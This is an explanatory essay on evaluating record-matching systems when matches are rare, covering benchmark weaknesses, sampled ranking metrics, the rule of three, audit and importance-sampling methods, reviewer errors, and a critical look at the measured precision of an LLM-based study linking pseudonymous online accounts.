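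The standard version of the benchmark has fewer matches, about 10.7 percent of pairs, and harder non-matches, which come from an earlier blocking step. Shrestha notes that other researchers reported an F1 of 0.849 for a language model on this version, and suggests that the lower share of matches probably explains the gap from 0.948. But re-weighting GPT-4o-mini's result to that share lowers its F1 only to about 0.945. Harder non-matches are a more likely explanation, though differences in the model or prompt could also contribute.

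The gap is much wider for word overlap. On the standard version, Papadakis and colleagues tested two methods that compare records by the words they share, and the better one had an F1 of 0.456. Shrestha's word-overlap method would have an F1 of about 0.93 after re-weighting to the same prevalence. The methods are not identical, since Shrestha compared only product names and chose the best threshold on the test pairs, but prevalence explains very little of the difference. Shrestha's threshold was a permissive 0.2, so two names had to share only a fifth of their distinct words to be accepted. A threshold that low can separate matches from random pairs of products, but not from pairs of different cameras by the same manufacturer.

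### Problems with the standard benchmarks

Even the standard benchmarks are often too easy. Papadakis and colleagues examined 13 that researchers commonly use to test machine-learning matchers, comparing the best F1 of several complex matchers with the best F1 of simple methods that apply a single similarity threshold. They considered a benchmark challenging if the best complex matcher beat the best simple method by more than five percentage points and still fell more than five points short of a perfect score. Only four of the 13 met both conditions, including Abt-Buy. On a set of restaurant listings, simple and complex methods both reached an F1 of 100 percent.

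Much of the problem comes from how the benchmarks' creators chose the non-matches. A loose blocking step keeps nearly every match but lets through many obvious non-matches, while a strict one leaves mostly pairs that are hard to classify. For most of the benchmarks, the creators did not document which method they used. Papadakis and colleagues ran a modern blocking method on two databases of computer science papers, and 95 percent of the remaining pairs were matches, which left few non-matches for a matcher to reject. In the existing benchmark built from the same databases, only 18 percent of the pairs are matches, which suggests that its creators included many obvious non-matches.

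Papadakis and colleagues then built eight new benchmarks from existing data. For each, they set the blocking method to keep about 90 percent of the matches with as few candidates as possible. Four of the eight passed all their tests of difficulty. For products sold by Walmart and Amazon, the best F1 was 72 percent on the new benchmark and 85 percent on the old one.

A benchmark can become more imbalanced without becoming harder. Matches make up 2.9 percent of the pairs in the new Abt-Buy benchmark, down from 10.7 percent in the old one, yet the best F1 rose slightly, from 89 to 91 percent. The blocking step had to keep 31 candidates per product to find enough of the matches, and many of those candidates were probably easy to reject. The new benchmark also provided more than three times as many training pairs.

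Wang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging the Gap between Reality and Ideality of Entity Matching*, examined two other reasons benchmarks make matchers look better than they are. Test records often also appear in the training data, as 96 percent do in Abt-Buy, and benchmarks contain too few non-matches. Wang and colleagues collected 126,277 records of 10,000 products from a Chinese shopping site and trained Ditto, then among the best matchers. They tested it on records it had seen in training and on new products, first with three non-matches for every match and then with 100.

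These scores are enough to estimate the underlying error rates. With *k* non-matches for every match,

F1 = 2*R* / (1 + *R* + *kF*)

If recall and the false-positive rate were the same at both ratios, the two F1 scores determine both of them:

| Test records | F1 with 3 non-matches per match | F1 with 100 | Implied recall | Implied false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 93.1% | 38.5% | 95% | 3.0% |
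| New products | 67.8% | 14.5% | 62% | 6.9% |

For new products, Ditto missed far more matches and accepted more than twice as many non-matches. Its implied precision at the higher ratio is about 8 percent. Changing the ratio in the training data did not solve the problem.

Wang and colleagues chose 100 non-matches per match because a blocking step may keep about 100 candidates for each record. However, they drew the non-matches at random from different products, not from the candidates that blocking would keep. The ratio is therefore realistic, but these non-matches are probably easier to tell from matches than the ones left after blocking, so even an F1 of 14.5 percent could be optimistic for real candidates.

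### Ranking against a few sampled candidates

The same problem affects tests that rank candidates instead of accepting or rejecting pairs. A recommender system may have to choose from thousands of films. Scoring all of them for every user is slow, so many researchers have instead ranked the film the user went on to watch against about 100 random others. *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation* (Krichene and Rendle, 2020) shows that this shortcut can reverse the order of the systems being compared.

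An invented example in the extended abstract of their paper has 10,000 items and five test cases, each with one right answer. Recommender A always ranks the right item 100th. Recommender C ranks it second in one case and below 200th in the other four. A user who looks only at the top ten results would find the right item once with C and never with A. The score for each case is average precision, which is one divided by the rank when there is only one right answer.

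| | Average precision, all items | Average precision, 99 sampled items | Right item in top ten, all items | Right item in top ten, 99 sampled items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.010 | 0.630 | 0% | 100% |
| C | 0.101 | 0.325 | 20% | 57% |

C scores ten times as high as A with all the items, but A scores nearly twice as high as C with the sample. This happens because A ranks only 99 of the 9,999 wrong items above the right one, so a random sample of 99 wrong items contains about one of those on average. The right item then usually comes first or second.

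Krichene and Rendle found the same reversal with real data from MovieLens, a film recommendation site. They hid the latest film that each of 6,040 users had rated and tested how highly three recommenders ranked it. On three measures that reward high ranks, the recommender that was worst on the full catalogue looked best when the test used 100 sampled films. Repeating the test with new samples would not help, because sampling introduces a consistent bias that differs between recommenders. Without a correction, the test needed more than 1,000 sampled films, about a third of the catalogue, for these measures to put two of the recommenders in the right order. The area under the ROC curve kept the right order throughout, because it depends on the average chance of outranking a random wrong item. But it gives no special weight to the top of the list, which is the part users see.

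A search for one person among many records has the same weakness. Suppose 99 people in a pool of 10,000 resemble the query more than the true match does, so the system ranks the true match 100th. If a test includes only the true match and 99 random records from the pool, there is a 37 percent chance that it contains none of those lookalikes and the system ranks the true match first.

Krichene and Rendle suggest estimating the true rank from the rank in the sample. If the pool has *n* candidates and the test samples *m* wrong ones, the estimate is

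estimated rank = 1 + (*n* − 1)(sampled rank − 1)/*m*

A simple correction scales an item's rank in the sample up to the full pool, so a right item that comes second among 99 sampled wrong items gets an estimated rank of 102 in a pool of 10,000. This correction made comparisons between the film recommenders more reliable. But an item that comes first in the sample gets an estimated rank of 1, whether its true rank is 1 or 50. More elaborate corrections reduce the bias but make the results noisier, so Krichene and Rendle recommend ranking all the candidates whenever possible.

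### What pairwise benchmarks can still measure

A benchmark that cannot predict deployed precision can still be used to compare matchers on the same pairs. *Beyond Scale and Generation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used nine datasets this way. The researchers trained language models in 1,215 runs, varying model size, earlier training and how the model compared two records. They left out several nearly solved benchmarks and included one in which 80 percent of the products were "corner cases", with very similar non-matches. Models that read both records together consistently beat models that converted each record to numbers separately. Any benchmark records that the models had already seen in training should have affected these comparisons less than they would affect an absolute score, because the comparisons used the same family of models and the same data.

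Such comparisons can also reveal weaknesses that don't show up in an overall score. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models sometimes had lower precision when the test data differed from the training data, because they relied more on shortcuts. In the sanctions benchmark, the language models missed some matches between names in different alphabets. A developer can use that information to decide what to fix, even without knowing how common each kind of pair will be in use.

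The comparison is most useful when researchers publish recall and a separate false-positive rate for each kind of non-match, as Gupta did. Users can then average those rates, weighted by the share of each kind in their own data. If a tenth of the non-matches in a candidate pool share a distinctive word and the rest resemble random pairs, Gupta's letter-sequence method should have a false-positive rate of about 0.46 percent. However, the published rate of 0.0 percent for random pairs is rounded. A rate of 0.04 percent would also round to 0.0, and it could produce many false positives when matches are rare.

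## How many labelled pairs it takes to know the precision

A matcher with a measured false-positive rate of exactly zero may still accept some random non-matching pairs. If its true false-positive rate is 1 in 10,000, it has a 90 percent chance of making no errors on 1,000 random non-matches. In a search where one pair in a million is a match, it would return more than 100 wrong pairs for every right one.

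### When a test finds no false positives

Suppose evaluators draw *n* non-matches at random and independently, and the true false-positive rate is *F*. The chance that the system accepts none of them is (1 − *F*)^*n*. This chance falls as *F* rises, and it reaches 5 percent when

(1 − *F*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *F*) = −2.996. For small *F*, ln(1 − *F*) is very close to −*F*, so

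*F* ≈ 3/*n*

If the error rate were higher than 3/*n*, a test of *n* labelled pairs would show no errors less than one time in twenty. When a test shows no errors, statisticians therefore treat 3/*n* as a 95 percent upper bound on the rate, which is called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* takes the rule from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and reminds surgeons not to assume that a technique is safe because no patient has yet come to harm.

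If there are no false positives among 300 labelled non-matches, the upper bound on the false positive rate is 1 in 100. With 30,000 non-matches, it falls to 1 in 10,000. Lowering it to 1 in a million takes about three million labelled non-matches, again with no false positives.

Labels for non-matches can take little work to get. Anyone with one record for each of 2,450 people known to be distinct already has three million non-matching pairs. But many of these pairs share a record, so they are not independent, and the rule of three can give a bound that is much too low. Suppose one record in 10,000 is nearly blank, and the system links each nearly blank record to 5 percent of all the others but makes no other false links. The overall false-positive rate is then about 1 in 100,000, ten times the bound of 1 in a million that the rule of three gives when none of the three million pairs is a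 false positive. Yet 78 percent of samples of 2,450 records would contain no nearly blank record, and so no false positives.

### What the bound means for precision

Putting 3/*n* into the odds formula gives the lowest precision that is consistent with a test that found no false positives:

odds after acceptance ≥ π*Rn*/3 (approximately, when π is small)

The table assumes that recall is 90 percent and known exactly.

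| Non-matches labelled, no false positives | Prevalence 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 75% | 2.9% | 0.03% |
| 100,000 | 99.7% | 75% | 2.9% |
| 10 million | 99.997% | 99.7% | 75% |

To guarantee a precision of 90 percent with this recall, evaluators would need about 30/π labelled non-matches with no false positives among them. At one match per million pairs, that is 30 million. Three million with no false positives would establish that the false-positive rate is below one in a million, but would guarantee a precision of only 47 percent.

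These figures are lower limits, and treating them as best estimates is a different mistake. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue that a cautious upper bound can mislead when used in later calculations. Suppose a test of 10,000 non-matches has no false positives, prevalence is 1 in 10,000 and recall is 90 percent. Using the bound of 3/*n* as the false-positive rate gives a precision of 23 percent. A Bayesian estimate that starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely puts the rate at about 1/*n*, which gives 47 percent. Starting from the Jeffreys prior, another common choice, gives a rate of about 1/(2*n*) and a precision of 64 percent. Both assumptions are meant to be neutral, but there are too few data to override either. Winkler and colleagues recommend starting from what is already known, which for record matching might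 include how often two people in the population share a name and a birth date.

Drug safety has a similar problem. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators want companies to use the rule of three for some side effects that never appeared in trials, and this can make a side effect look more frequent than it is. A company that tested 300 patients would have to put the upper limit at 1 in 100, even for a side effect that affects one patient in a million.

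Once a test produces false positives, how accurately it measures the false-positive rate depends more on their number than on the number of pairs. The rate's relative standard error is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of false positives, or about 32 percent with ten and 10 percent with 100. Brabec and colleagues show how this error carries over to precision, using a hypothetical classifier with a recall of 0.6, give or take 0.06, and a false-positive rate of 0.001. If the false-positive rate is accurate to within 10 percent of its value, the range of possible precisions is never more than 10 percentage points wide. If it is accurate only to within 50 percent, the range can be 31 points wide. At a prevalence of about 1 in 690, precision could then be anywhere from 34 to 66 percent.

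A shortage of matches makes recall uncertain in the same way. *Automating the Expert Eye* (2026) tests a neural network that looks for a rare type of event in force measurements. Only 13 of the 970 test recordings contained one. The network found 12 of the 13 but flagged 77 recordings that had no event, so its precision was 13.5 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for its recall runs from 64 to 99.8 percent. The false-positive rate of 8 percent is much more certain because it comes from the 957 recordings without an event.

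### Labelling pairs at random

The most direct way to measure deployed precision and recall is to draw pairs at random from the whole population and label them. If one pair in a million is a match, finding 100 matches takes about 100 million labels. At five seconds each, that is about 70 years of full-time work.

Even a random sample with 100 matches gives only a rough estimate of recall. *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2020) gives the variance of a recall estimate from *N* random labels as *R*(1 − *R*)/(*N*π), where *R* is recall and π is the proportion of pairs that match. If recall is 90 percent, 100 matches give a standard error of 3 percentage points, or a 95 percent interval of about ±6 points. Estimating accuracy takes far fewer labels because every pair counts towards it, but accuracy is nearly useless when matches are rare.

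### Auditing the accepted pairs

Precision concerns only accepted pairs, so evaluators can draw a random sample of those and ignore the rest. With *k* labels and a precision of *P*, the 95 percent interval is roughly

*P* ± 1.96 × √(*P*(1 − *P*)/*k*)

At a precision of 90 percent, the margin of error is about ±6 points with 100 labels, ±3 with 400 and ±1.5 with 1,600. For a given precision, the margin does not depend on prevalence or the size of the population, so 400 labels are as informative for a billion pairs as for a million. The audit also needs no re-weighting, because the accepted pairs come from the population where the system is in use.

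*Linking data on women in public family law court proceedings* reports an audit of this kind, for links between family court records and mental health records in South London. The researchers sampled 100 of the linked women and searched their clinical notes for mentions of care proceedings that fitted the court dates. The notes confirmed 95 links and were inconclusive for the other five. If those five were all wrong, the confidence interval for precision would run from about 89 to 98 percent. If they were all right, the audit would have found no errors, and the rule of three would give a lower bound of 97 percent. The five undecided links therefore add about as much uncertainty as the sampling error.

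Auditors may also lean towards the system's answer if they know it. In *Record linkage under suboptimal conditions for data-intensive evaluation of primary care*, a study from Rio de Janeiro, two reviewers who knew whether each pair had been accepted checked random samples from each linkage method, and a supervisor settled disagreements. It would be safer to hide the system's decision, which evaluators can do by mixing some rejected pairs into the sample.

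An audit of accepted pairs gives no information about missed matches, and a small sample of rejected pairs gives very little. The town library's system rejected 499,440 pairs, ten of which were matches. If the librarian checked 1,000 of the rejected pairs, she would almost certainly find no matches. By the rule of three, up to 0.3 percent of the rejected pairs, or about 1,500, could still be matches. The system found 40 matches, so its recall could be anything from 3 to 100 percent.

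### Sampling more heavily where the score is informative

Most rejected pairs have very low scores, so the missed matches are probably among the few close to the threshold. Evaluators can label a larger share of the high-scoring pairs, then weight each labelled pair by the number of pairs it represents in the population to correct for this.

Suppose a system has scored a million pairs and accepted 1,000 of them. The evaluators split the pairs into two groups, or strata. The upper stratum contains the 10,000 highest-scoring pairs, including all the accepted ones, and the lower stratum contains the other 990,000. They label 1,000 pairs from each, so a labelled pair has a weight of 10 in the upper stratum and 990 in the lower.

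| | Labelled pairs | Weight | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper, accepted, match | 90 | 10 | 900 |
| Upper, accepted, non-match | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Upper, rejected, match | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Upper, rejected, non-match | 890 | 10 | 8,900 |
| Lower, rejected, match | 0 | 990 | 0 |
| Lower, rejected, non-match | 1,000 | 990 | 990,000 |

Estimated precision and recall are both 900/1,000, or 90 percent. If the evaluators had instead drawn their 2,000 pairs at random from the full million, they would have expected only two accepted pairs and two matches.

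The recall estimate is fragile. If one of the 1,000 labelled pairs in the lower stratum had been a match, it would have represented 990 missed matches, and estimated recall would have dropped to 45 percent. Without the weights, that match would have counted the same as any other, and estimated recall would have been 89 percent. Even with no matches found in the lower stratum, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 2,970 matches there, which would put recall at 23 percent. The estimate of 90 percent is credible only if there are other reasons to think that low-scoring pairs almost never match.

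### How OASIS chooses which pairs to label

Statisticians call this method importance sampling when the chance of selecting an item depends on how much its label is likely to affect the estimate. Marchant and Rubinstein (2017), in *In Search of an Entity Resolution OASIS*, developed a version for record matching that changes those chances as the labels come in. It works as follows:

1. Divide the pairs into strata by score. The standard rule counts the pairs in narrow score bands, takes the square root of each count and cuts the running total into equal steps. This puts enormous numbers of low-scoring pairs in a few strata and leaves very small strata at the top. Between 30 and 60 strata worked well for most datasets.
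2. Guess the share of matches in each stratum from its average score.
3. Use these guesses to calculate how often to sample each stratum.
4. Draw a stratum with those probabilities, draw a pair at random from it, and ask a reviewer whether the pair matches.
5. Give the pair a weight equal to the stratum's share of all pairs divided by the probability of drawing that stratum.
6. Update the stratum's estimated share of matches and the overall estimate, then return to step 3.

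The estimated precision is the total weight of the accepted pairs that the reviewer called matches, divided by the total weight of all the accepted pairs drawn.

The formula in step 3 depends on what the evaluators want to measure. For precision, it ignores rejected pairs. If *m* is the estimated chance that an accepted pair is a match, the ideal sampling rate for the pair is proportional to

√(*P*²(1 − *m*) + (1 − *P*)²*m*)

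When precision is about 90 percent, the algorithm samples accepted pairs that are almost certainly not matches nine times as often as those that almost certainly are (relative rates of 0.9 and 0.1). To estimate F1, it also samples rejected pairs, at a rate proportional to the square root of *m*, the probability that the pair is a match. A rejected pair with a 1 in 100 chance of being a match is therefore ten times as likely to be drawn as one with a 1 in 10,000 chance.

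If OASIS followed the formula exactly, some strata could have no chance of selection, and matches in them would never be found. OASIS therefore makes a small share of its draws (one in 1,000 in the experiments) in proportion to the size of the strata. Marchant and Rubinstein prove that, with this safeguard, the estimates converge on the true values even if the initial guesses are poor, although poor guesses increase the number of labels needed.

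### How many labels it saves

Marchant and Rubinstein tested OASIS on five record-matching datasets for which they already knew which pairs matched. They drew a smaller random pool of pairs from each dataset to keep the comparison with slower methods practical, and ran each method 1,000 times on every pool. The last column below is calculated from the other figures.

| Pool | Pairs | Matches | Precision | Recall | Accepted pairs |
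|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Google products | 676,267 | 200 | 59.7% | 18.5% | 62 |
| Restaurant listings | 149,747 | 45 | 90.9% | 88.8% | 44 |
| Computer science papers (DBLP-ACM) | 53,946 | 20 | 100% | 90% | 18 |
| Abt and Buy products | 53,753 | 50 | 91.6% | 44% | 24 |
| Citations (Cora) | 328,291 | 6,874 | 84.1% | 83.7% | about 6,840 |

Marchant and Rubinstein measured error in F1. On the Amazon and Google pool, OASIS needed 83 percent fewer labels than the best earlier method to bring the average error down to 0.01. It beat the other methods on every pool except Cora, where matches are much more common and all the methods did about equally well. Dividing the pairs into strata and sampling each in proportion to its size helped little, because nearly all the labels still went to obvious non-matches.

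In 2020, Marchant and Rubinstein extended the method to other measures, including whole precision-recall curves, and derived approximate confidence intervals. They also arranged the strata in a tree, so that a label in one stratum informs the estimates for its neighbours. They tested the new method on four of the record-matching pools and three new ones, covering insurance claims, card fraud and tweets. After 2,000 labels, it had the lowest or joint lowest error in F1 on six of the seven pools. On the Abt and Buy pool, the mean squared error of random sampling was at least ten times that of the importance sampling methods, so its typical error was more than three times as large. This is unsurprising, since 2,000 random pairs from that pool contain about two matches on average.

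With 5,000 labels, precision-recall curves from importance sampling stayed close to the true curve for that pool, while those from random sampling varied so much that Marchant and Rubinstein call them essentially useless. On the tweets, where the two classes are about equally common, importance sampling had no advantage. Adapting the sampling to new labels helped little when the classifier's scores already predicted the chance of a match well.

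None of these methods is needed to find only the precision of the four smaller sets of accepted pairs. Checking all 24 accepted pairs in the Abt and Buy pool would give the exact answer. For longer lists, the methods can reduce the number of labels needed, but only to a limited extent. The algebra that Marchant and Rubinstein use to find the smallest possible error in recall also applies to precision. At a precision of 90 percent, it implies that even ideal sampling would need about 144 labels to do as well as a simple audit of 400. The methods can save many more labels in estimating recall and F1, which depend on finding missed matches.

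In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) propose a simpler design for companies that send items out for labelling in a single batch and so cannot adjust the sample as labels come in. Their method allocates labels to strata in proportion to their size but, within each stratum, favours the items the classifier is most likely to have got wrong. They tested it on several datasets, including 342,035 items from a private dataset on which the classifier was wrong 0.44 percent of the time.

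| Method | Efficiency with 500 labels | Efficiency with 2,500 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 1 | 1 |
| Strata only | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Importance sampling only | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| Both | 6.3 | 4.5 |

An efficiency of 6.3 means that 500 labels give as accurate an estimate as about 3,150 random ones. Even then, the standard error would be around 0.12 percentage points on a rate of 0.44 percent. The combined method is not always best, as the last column shows. On a small set of breast cancer data, importance sampling alone did slightly worse than random sampling because the scores predicted the errors poorly, and adding strata corrected this. These experiments measured the overall error rate, which counts both false positives and missed matches, so the efficiencies may not apply to precision.

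Some methods try to estimate precision without labelling. *CAVA* (2026) uses a formula based on estimated error rates to estimate the precision of a filter that flags bad labels in training data. The estimate was within 1.5 points of the truth on synthetic data, which fitted the formula's assumptions. On human-labelled data, it was between 15 and 57 points too low, because real errors concentrate on ambiguous images.

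### When the labels are wrong

Every calculation so far assumes that reviewers are always right, but they make errors too, and the base-rate formula applies to them as it does to any matching system. Suppose they recognise every match but also label 1 percent of non-matches as matches. If they label a million random pairs from a population where one pair in 10,000 matches, they will find the 100 true matches and report another 9,999 that are false, so 99 percent of their "matches" will be mistakes.

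Having a second reviewer check every reported match would still leave many false ones. If the two reviewers made mistakes independently, they would both wrongly accept 1 in 10,000 non-matches, and half of the confirmed matches would be false. In practice, they would tend to accept the same lookalikes, so the false share could be higher.

The same reviewers would have little effect on an audit of accepted pairs. If 360 of 400 pairs are matches, a 1 percent error rate on the other 40 would add less than one false match on average. In the two-stratum example, however, the reviewers would report about ten false matches in the lower stratum, each with a weight of 990, and estimated recall would fall from 90 percent to about 8 percent. Evaluators should therefore take special care to check labels that carry large weights.

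Real reference labels have errors of this size. *Comparing record linkage software programs and algorithms using real-world data* used hospital record numbers to decide which pairs were true matches. Of 30,536 pairs that agreed on name, date of birth and gender, 809 had record numbers that did not match, for a measured precision of 97.4 percent. A manual review of 86 of the 809 suggested that in nearly all of them both records probably belonged to the same person, and the numbers usually differed because one patient had been given two. The real precision was therefore probably close to 100 percent.

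People reviewing the same records also disagree. In *Enhancing Patient Identification Accuracy in Shared Child Health Records*, a study from Laos, three reviewers judged 5,740 potential matches and accepted 3,409, 3,311 and 3,240. The final consensus was 3,191. Measured precision for the rule that proposed these candidates would range from 56 to 59 percent, depending on whose judgement one used.

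The mix of cases can change how reviewers judge. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When 10 percent of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1 percent of those cells on average. Taking the majority vote of seven students raised the miss rate, because voting amplifies an error that most voters share. When 90 percent of the images showed cancerous cells, the students misclassified more than half of the non-cancerous ones.

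If people reviewing records behaved the same way, they would overlook matches among random pairs and false links in an audit of mostly correct ones. If they passed half of the false links, the audit would measure a precision of 95 percent when the true figure was 90 percent. The effect could be smaller for experienced clerks, who may be less suggestible than students looking at unfamiliar cells. In a field experiment on a medical labelling platform, Epping and colleagues kept the share of cancerous cells in the unlabelled images at 20 percent but raised it from 20 to 50 percent in the practice images that gave labellers feedback. Labellers then missed fewer cases, as they did when asked for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. An auditor could try something similar by mixing known false links into the sample.

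Evaluators can also correct for reviewers' errors if they know the error rates. If reviewers miss 5 percent of matches and wrongly accept 1 percent of non-matches, a true precision of 90 percent will be measured as 85.6 percent. Evaluators can recover the 90 percent by subtracting 0.01 from 0.856 and dividing by 0.94, the difference between the rates at which reviewers accept matches (0.95) and non-matches (0.01). To learn those rates, evaluators need some pairs with more reliable labels. *A guide to evaluating linkage quality for the analysis of linked data* suggests a further data source with complete identifiers as one way to get such pairs.

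### When nobody knows the prevalence

Re-weighting a test result requires knowing the prevalence of matches in the population, and estimating that precisely would take about as many labels as measuring recall directly. An audit of accepted pairs at least gives a lower limit on the prevalence. If a system accepts 1,000 of a million pairs and the audit finds a precision of 90 percent, the population contains about 900 matches plus any the system missed.

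With an estimate of recall, evaluators can go further. *SCARCE* (2026), a method for estimating how often rare failures occur, uses the relation

prevalence = share accepted × precision / recall

For the town library this gives 50 matches, the correct number. But the method applies the precision and recall measured in one population to new ones. That is reasonable when ordinary cases score so far below the threshold that there are almost no false positives. Otherwise precision falls with prevalence, as the base-rate formula shows. If the library had only 25 matching pairs, the system would accept about 20 of them and the same 20 non-matches as before. The old precision of 67 percent would then give an estimate of 33 matches instead of 25.

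When the prevalence is uncertain, evaluators can report precision over its plausible range and include the uncertainty in the false-positive rate. For example, if a test finds ten false positives among a million non-matches drawn independently at random, the 95 percent interval for the false-positive rate is about 5 to 18 per million.

| Prevalence | Precision, best estimate | Range from the false-positive rate |
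|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 98.9% | 98–99.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 83–95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 47% | 33–65% |
| 1 in a million | 8% | 5–16% |

Labelling another million non-matches would narrow the ranges within each row, but it would not help anyone choose between the rows. Auditing 400 accepted pairs once the system is in use would do that with far fewer labels. About 360 of the 400 pairs should be matches if prevalence is 1 in 10,000, and about 190 if it is 1 in 100,000.

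## A test case: linking pseudonymous accounts with language models

Identifying someone who writes online under a pseudonym can mean searching a pool of millions of candidates, and the right one may not be among them. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, automated this search with large language models. They report that their system found more than half of the matches at 90 percent precision in a pool of 89,000 accounts. They measured this on accounts that were probably easier to match than average. They also report that the system would still find some matches at the same precision if only one query in 10,000 had a match, but this claim goes far beyond what their experiment could measure.

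Their system works in four steps. First, a language model summarises what each account reveals about its owner, such as a city, a job or a hobby. The system then turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and finds the candidates closest to the query. Next, a language model reads the summaries of these candidates and picks the likeliest match. Finally, the system scores its confidence in that match and returns the match only if the score clears a threshold. A simpler version, embedding search, skips the third step and uses only the closest candidate.

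### Where the known links came from

To measure precision, researchers must know who owns each account, and they don't know this for truly anonymous accounts. Lermen and colleagues therefore used accounts whose owners had identified themselves, and also split single accounts in two.

The first kind of test matches profiles on LinkedIn, a professional networking site, with accounts on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The researchers found 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from their Hacker News accounts. A language model removed names, web addresses, usernames and other direct identifiers from those accounts, but left in institutions, places, interests and the names of colleagues. The system then had to find each person's account among about 89,000 active ones.

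People who link to their own professional profile have little reason to hide what they do for a living. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that profiles edited in this way are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. The choice of accounts may also inflate the measured precision. If most of the other accounts in the pool contain less about their owners' careers, they are easy to rule out, and a pool of people who all discussed their careers would produce more false matches. Precision could also be underestimated, because some people have a second account that the researchers didn't know about, and a correct match to it could be counted as wrong.

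The second kind of test uses Reddit, a site divided into forums on particular subjects. In one version, the researchers separated what 9,781 people wrote in the largest film forum from what the same people wrote in five smaller ones. The system saw only the films each person mentioned, with estimated ratings and dates. It found 8.5 percent of the matches at 90 percent precision. Recall was 3.1 percent for people with only one film in common between the two sets and 48.1 percent for those with ten or more. The researchers left out people with none, although a real search would include them.

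In the other version, the researchers split each account by time, with a one-year gap between the halves. They used only accounts that had been active for at least three years and had at least 100 comments in each half. The full system found 67.3 percent of the matches at 90 percent precision in a pool of 10,000.

Splitting avoids the need for people who have named themselves, but both halves come from one account with one persona. Someone who opens a second account to keep part of their life separate may write about different things there and write much less. Research on identifying authors by their writing style has found a similar problem. *Blogs and Twitter Feeds* reports an accuracy of 93 percent among blogs and 99 percent among Twitter feeds, but the same method did drastically worse at matching a person's blog to their Twitter feed. An adapted method raised accuracy on that task to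 89 percent.

### Growing the pool to 89,000 accounts

To measure the effect of pool size, Lermen and colleagues ran the LinkedIn test on random subsets of the Hacker News accounts. All 987 queries had a match in the pool. The table gives recall at 90 percent precision, and the last three rows are projections.

| Candidates | With reasoning | Embedding search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.0% | 74.0% |
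| 1,000 | 68.3% | 47.6% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 40.3% |
| 89,000 | 55.2% | 26.6% |
| 1 million (projected) | 45.1% | 12.1% |
| 10 million (projected) | 36.2% | 0% |
| 100 million (projected) | 27.4% | 0% |

With 89,000 candidates, the reasoning system gave about 545 right answers and 60 wrong ones, and returned nothing for the other 380 or so queries. Its recall fell by 13 percentage points as the pool grew from 1,000 to 89,000 candidates, compared with 21 for embedding search. The language model can use details that the embeddings don't distinguish, but it is given only the 100 closest candidates. A larger pool has more wrong candidates that can push the true match off that shortlist.

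The projections come from a straight line fitted to recall against the logarithm of the pool size. For the reasoning system, the line is

recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(*N*)

where *N* is the number of candidates. It passes within about 3.5 points of every measured value, but 100 million candidates is more than 1,000 times the largest pool tested.

The line assumes that each tenfold increase in candidates causes the same 8.9-point drop. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, successive tenfold increases caused drops of 7, 10 and then 14 points, because the threshold kept moving towards the middle of the matches' scores. A language model's scores may not behave that way, but the data don't rule it out. The projection also assumes that the new candidates resemble the queries about as much as active Hacker News users do. A hundred million people from the general population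 might be easier to reject than a hundred million programmers. Finally, the projection assumes that every query still has a match.

A similar projection for the accounts split by time gives a recall of about 35 percent with a million candidates. It is based on only three pool sizes, the largest being 10,000. Lermen and colleagues call it coarse and say readers should allow for large margins of error.

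Results at 99 percent precision are less stable even without extrapolation. For what appears to be the same system and the same 89,000 accounts, Lermen and colleagues report a recall of 45.1 percent in one place and 33.0 percent in another. These correspond to about 445 and 326 right answers, so staying at 99 percent precision allows only four wrong answers in the first case and three in the second. One or two high-scoring errors can thus change recall by many percentage points.

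### When only one query in 10,000 has a match

The LinkedIn test had no unmatched queries, so it could not measure the false-positive identification rate. Lermen and colleagues measured it on the Reddit accounts split by time. They ran about 5,000 queries with a match in the pool of 10,000 and about 5,000 without one. They then put the resulting error rates into the precision formula for unmatched queries, which let them vary the query match rate without running more searches.

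With the reasoning step, recall at 90 percent precision was 48 percent when every query had a match. It fell as matches became rarer but levelled off at around 9 percent, even when only one query in 10,000 had a match.

That result requires a false-positive identification rate no higher than about one in a million. Out of 10 million queries, 1,000 would have a match, and the system would find 90 of them. A precision of 90 percent then allows only ten wrong answers, even though nearly all of the 10 million queries have no match.

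With only 5,000 unmatched queries, the experiment could not measure a rate that low. A single false positive would put the rate at 1 in 5,000, and the 10 million queries would then produce about 2,000 wrong answers along with the 90 right ones, a precision of about 4 percent. The system must therefore have accepted none of the 5,000 at the threshold that gave the 9 percent. But by the rule of three, zero out of 5,000 is compatible with a rate of up to 3 in 5,000. At that rate, there would be 6,000 wrong answers and the precision would be about 1.5 percent. Lermen and colleagues do not report these precisions, which are calculated from their recall figure and the number of queries they ran.

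The same arithmetic explains why recall levels off. As matches become rarer, the threshold has to rise to keep precision at 90 percent, until it rejects every unmatched query in the sample. The estimated false-positive identification rate is then zero, so the formula gives the same recall whether one query in 10,000 has a match or one in a billion. Recall levels off at 9 percent once fewer than about one query in 50 has a match. A larger sample of unmatched queries would probably include some with higher scores, which would raise the threshold and lower recall below 9 percent.

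Zero is also an optimistic estimate of the error rate. Suppose the threshold is set just above the highest score among the 5,000 unmatched queries. A new unmatched query has a 1 in 5,001 chance of exceeding that score, because each of the 5,001 queries is equally likely to have the highest score. That error rate again gives a precision of about 4 percent.

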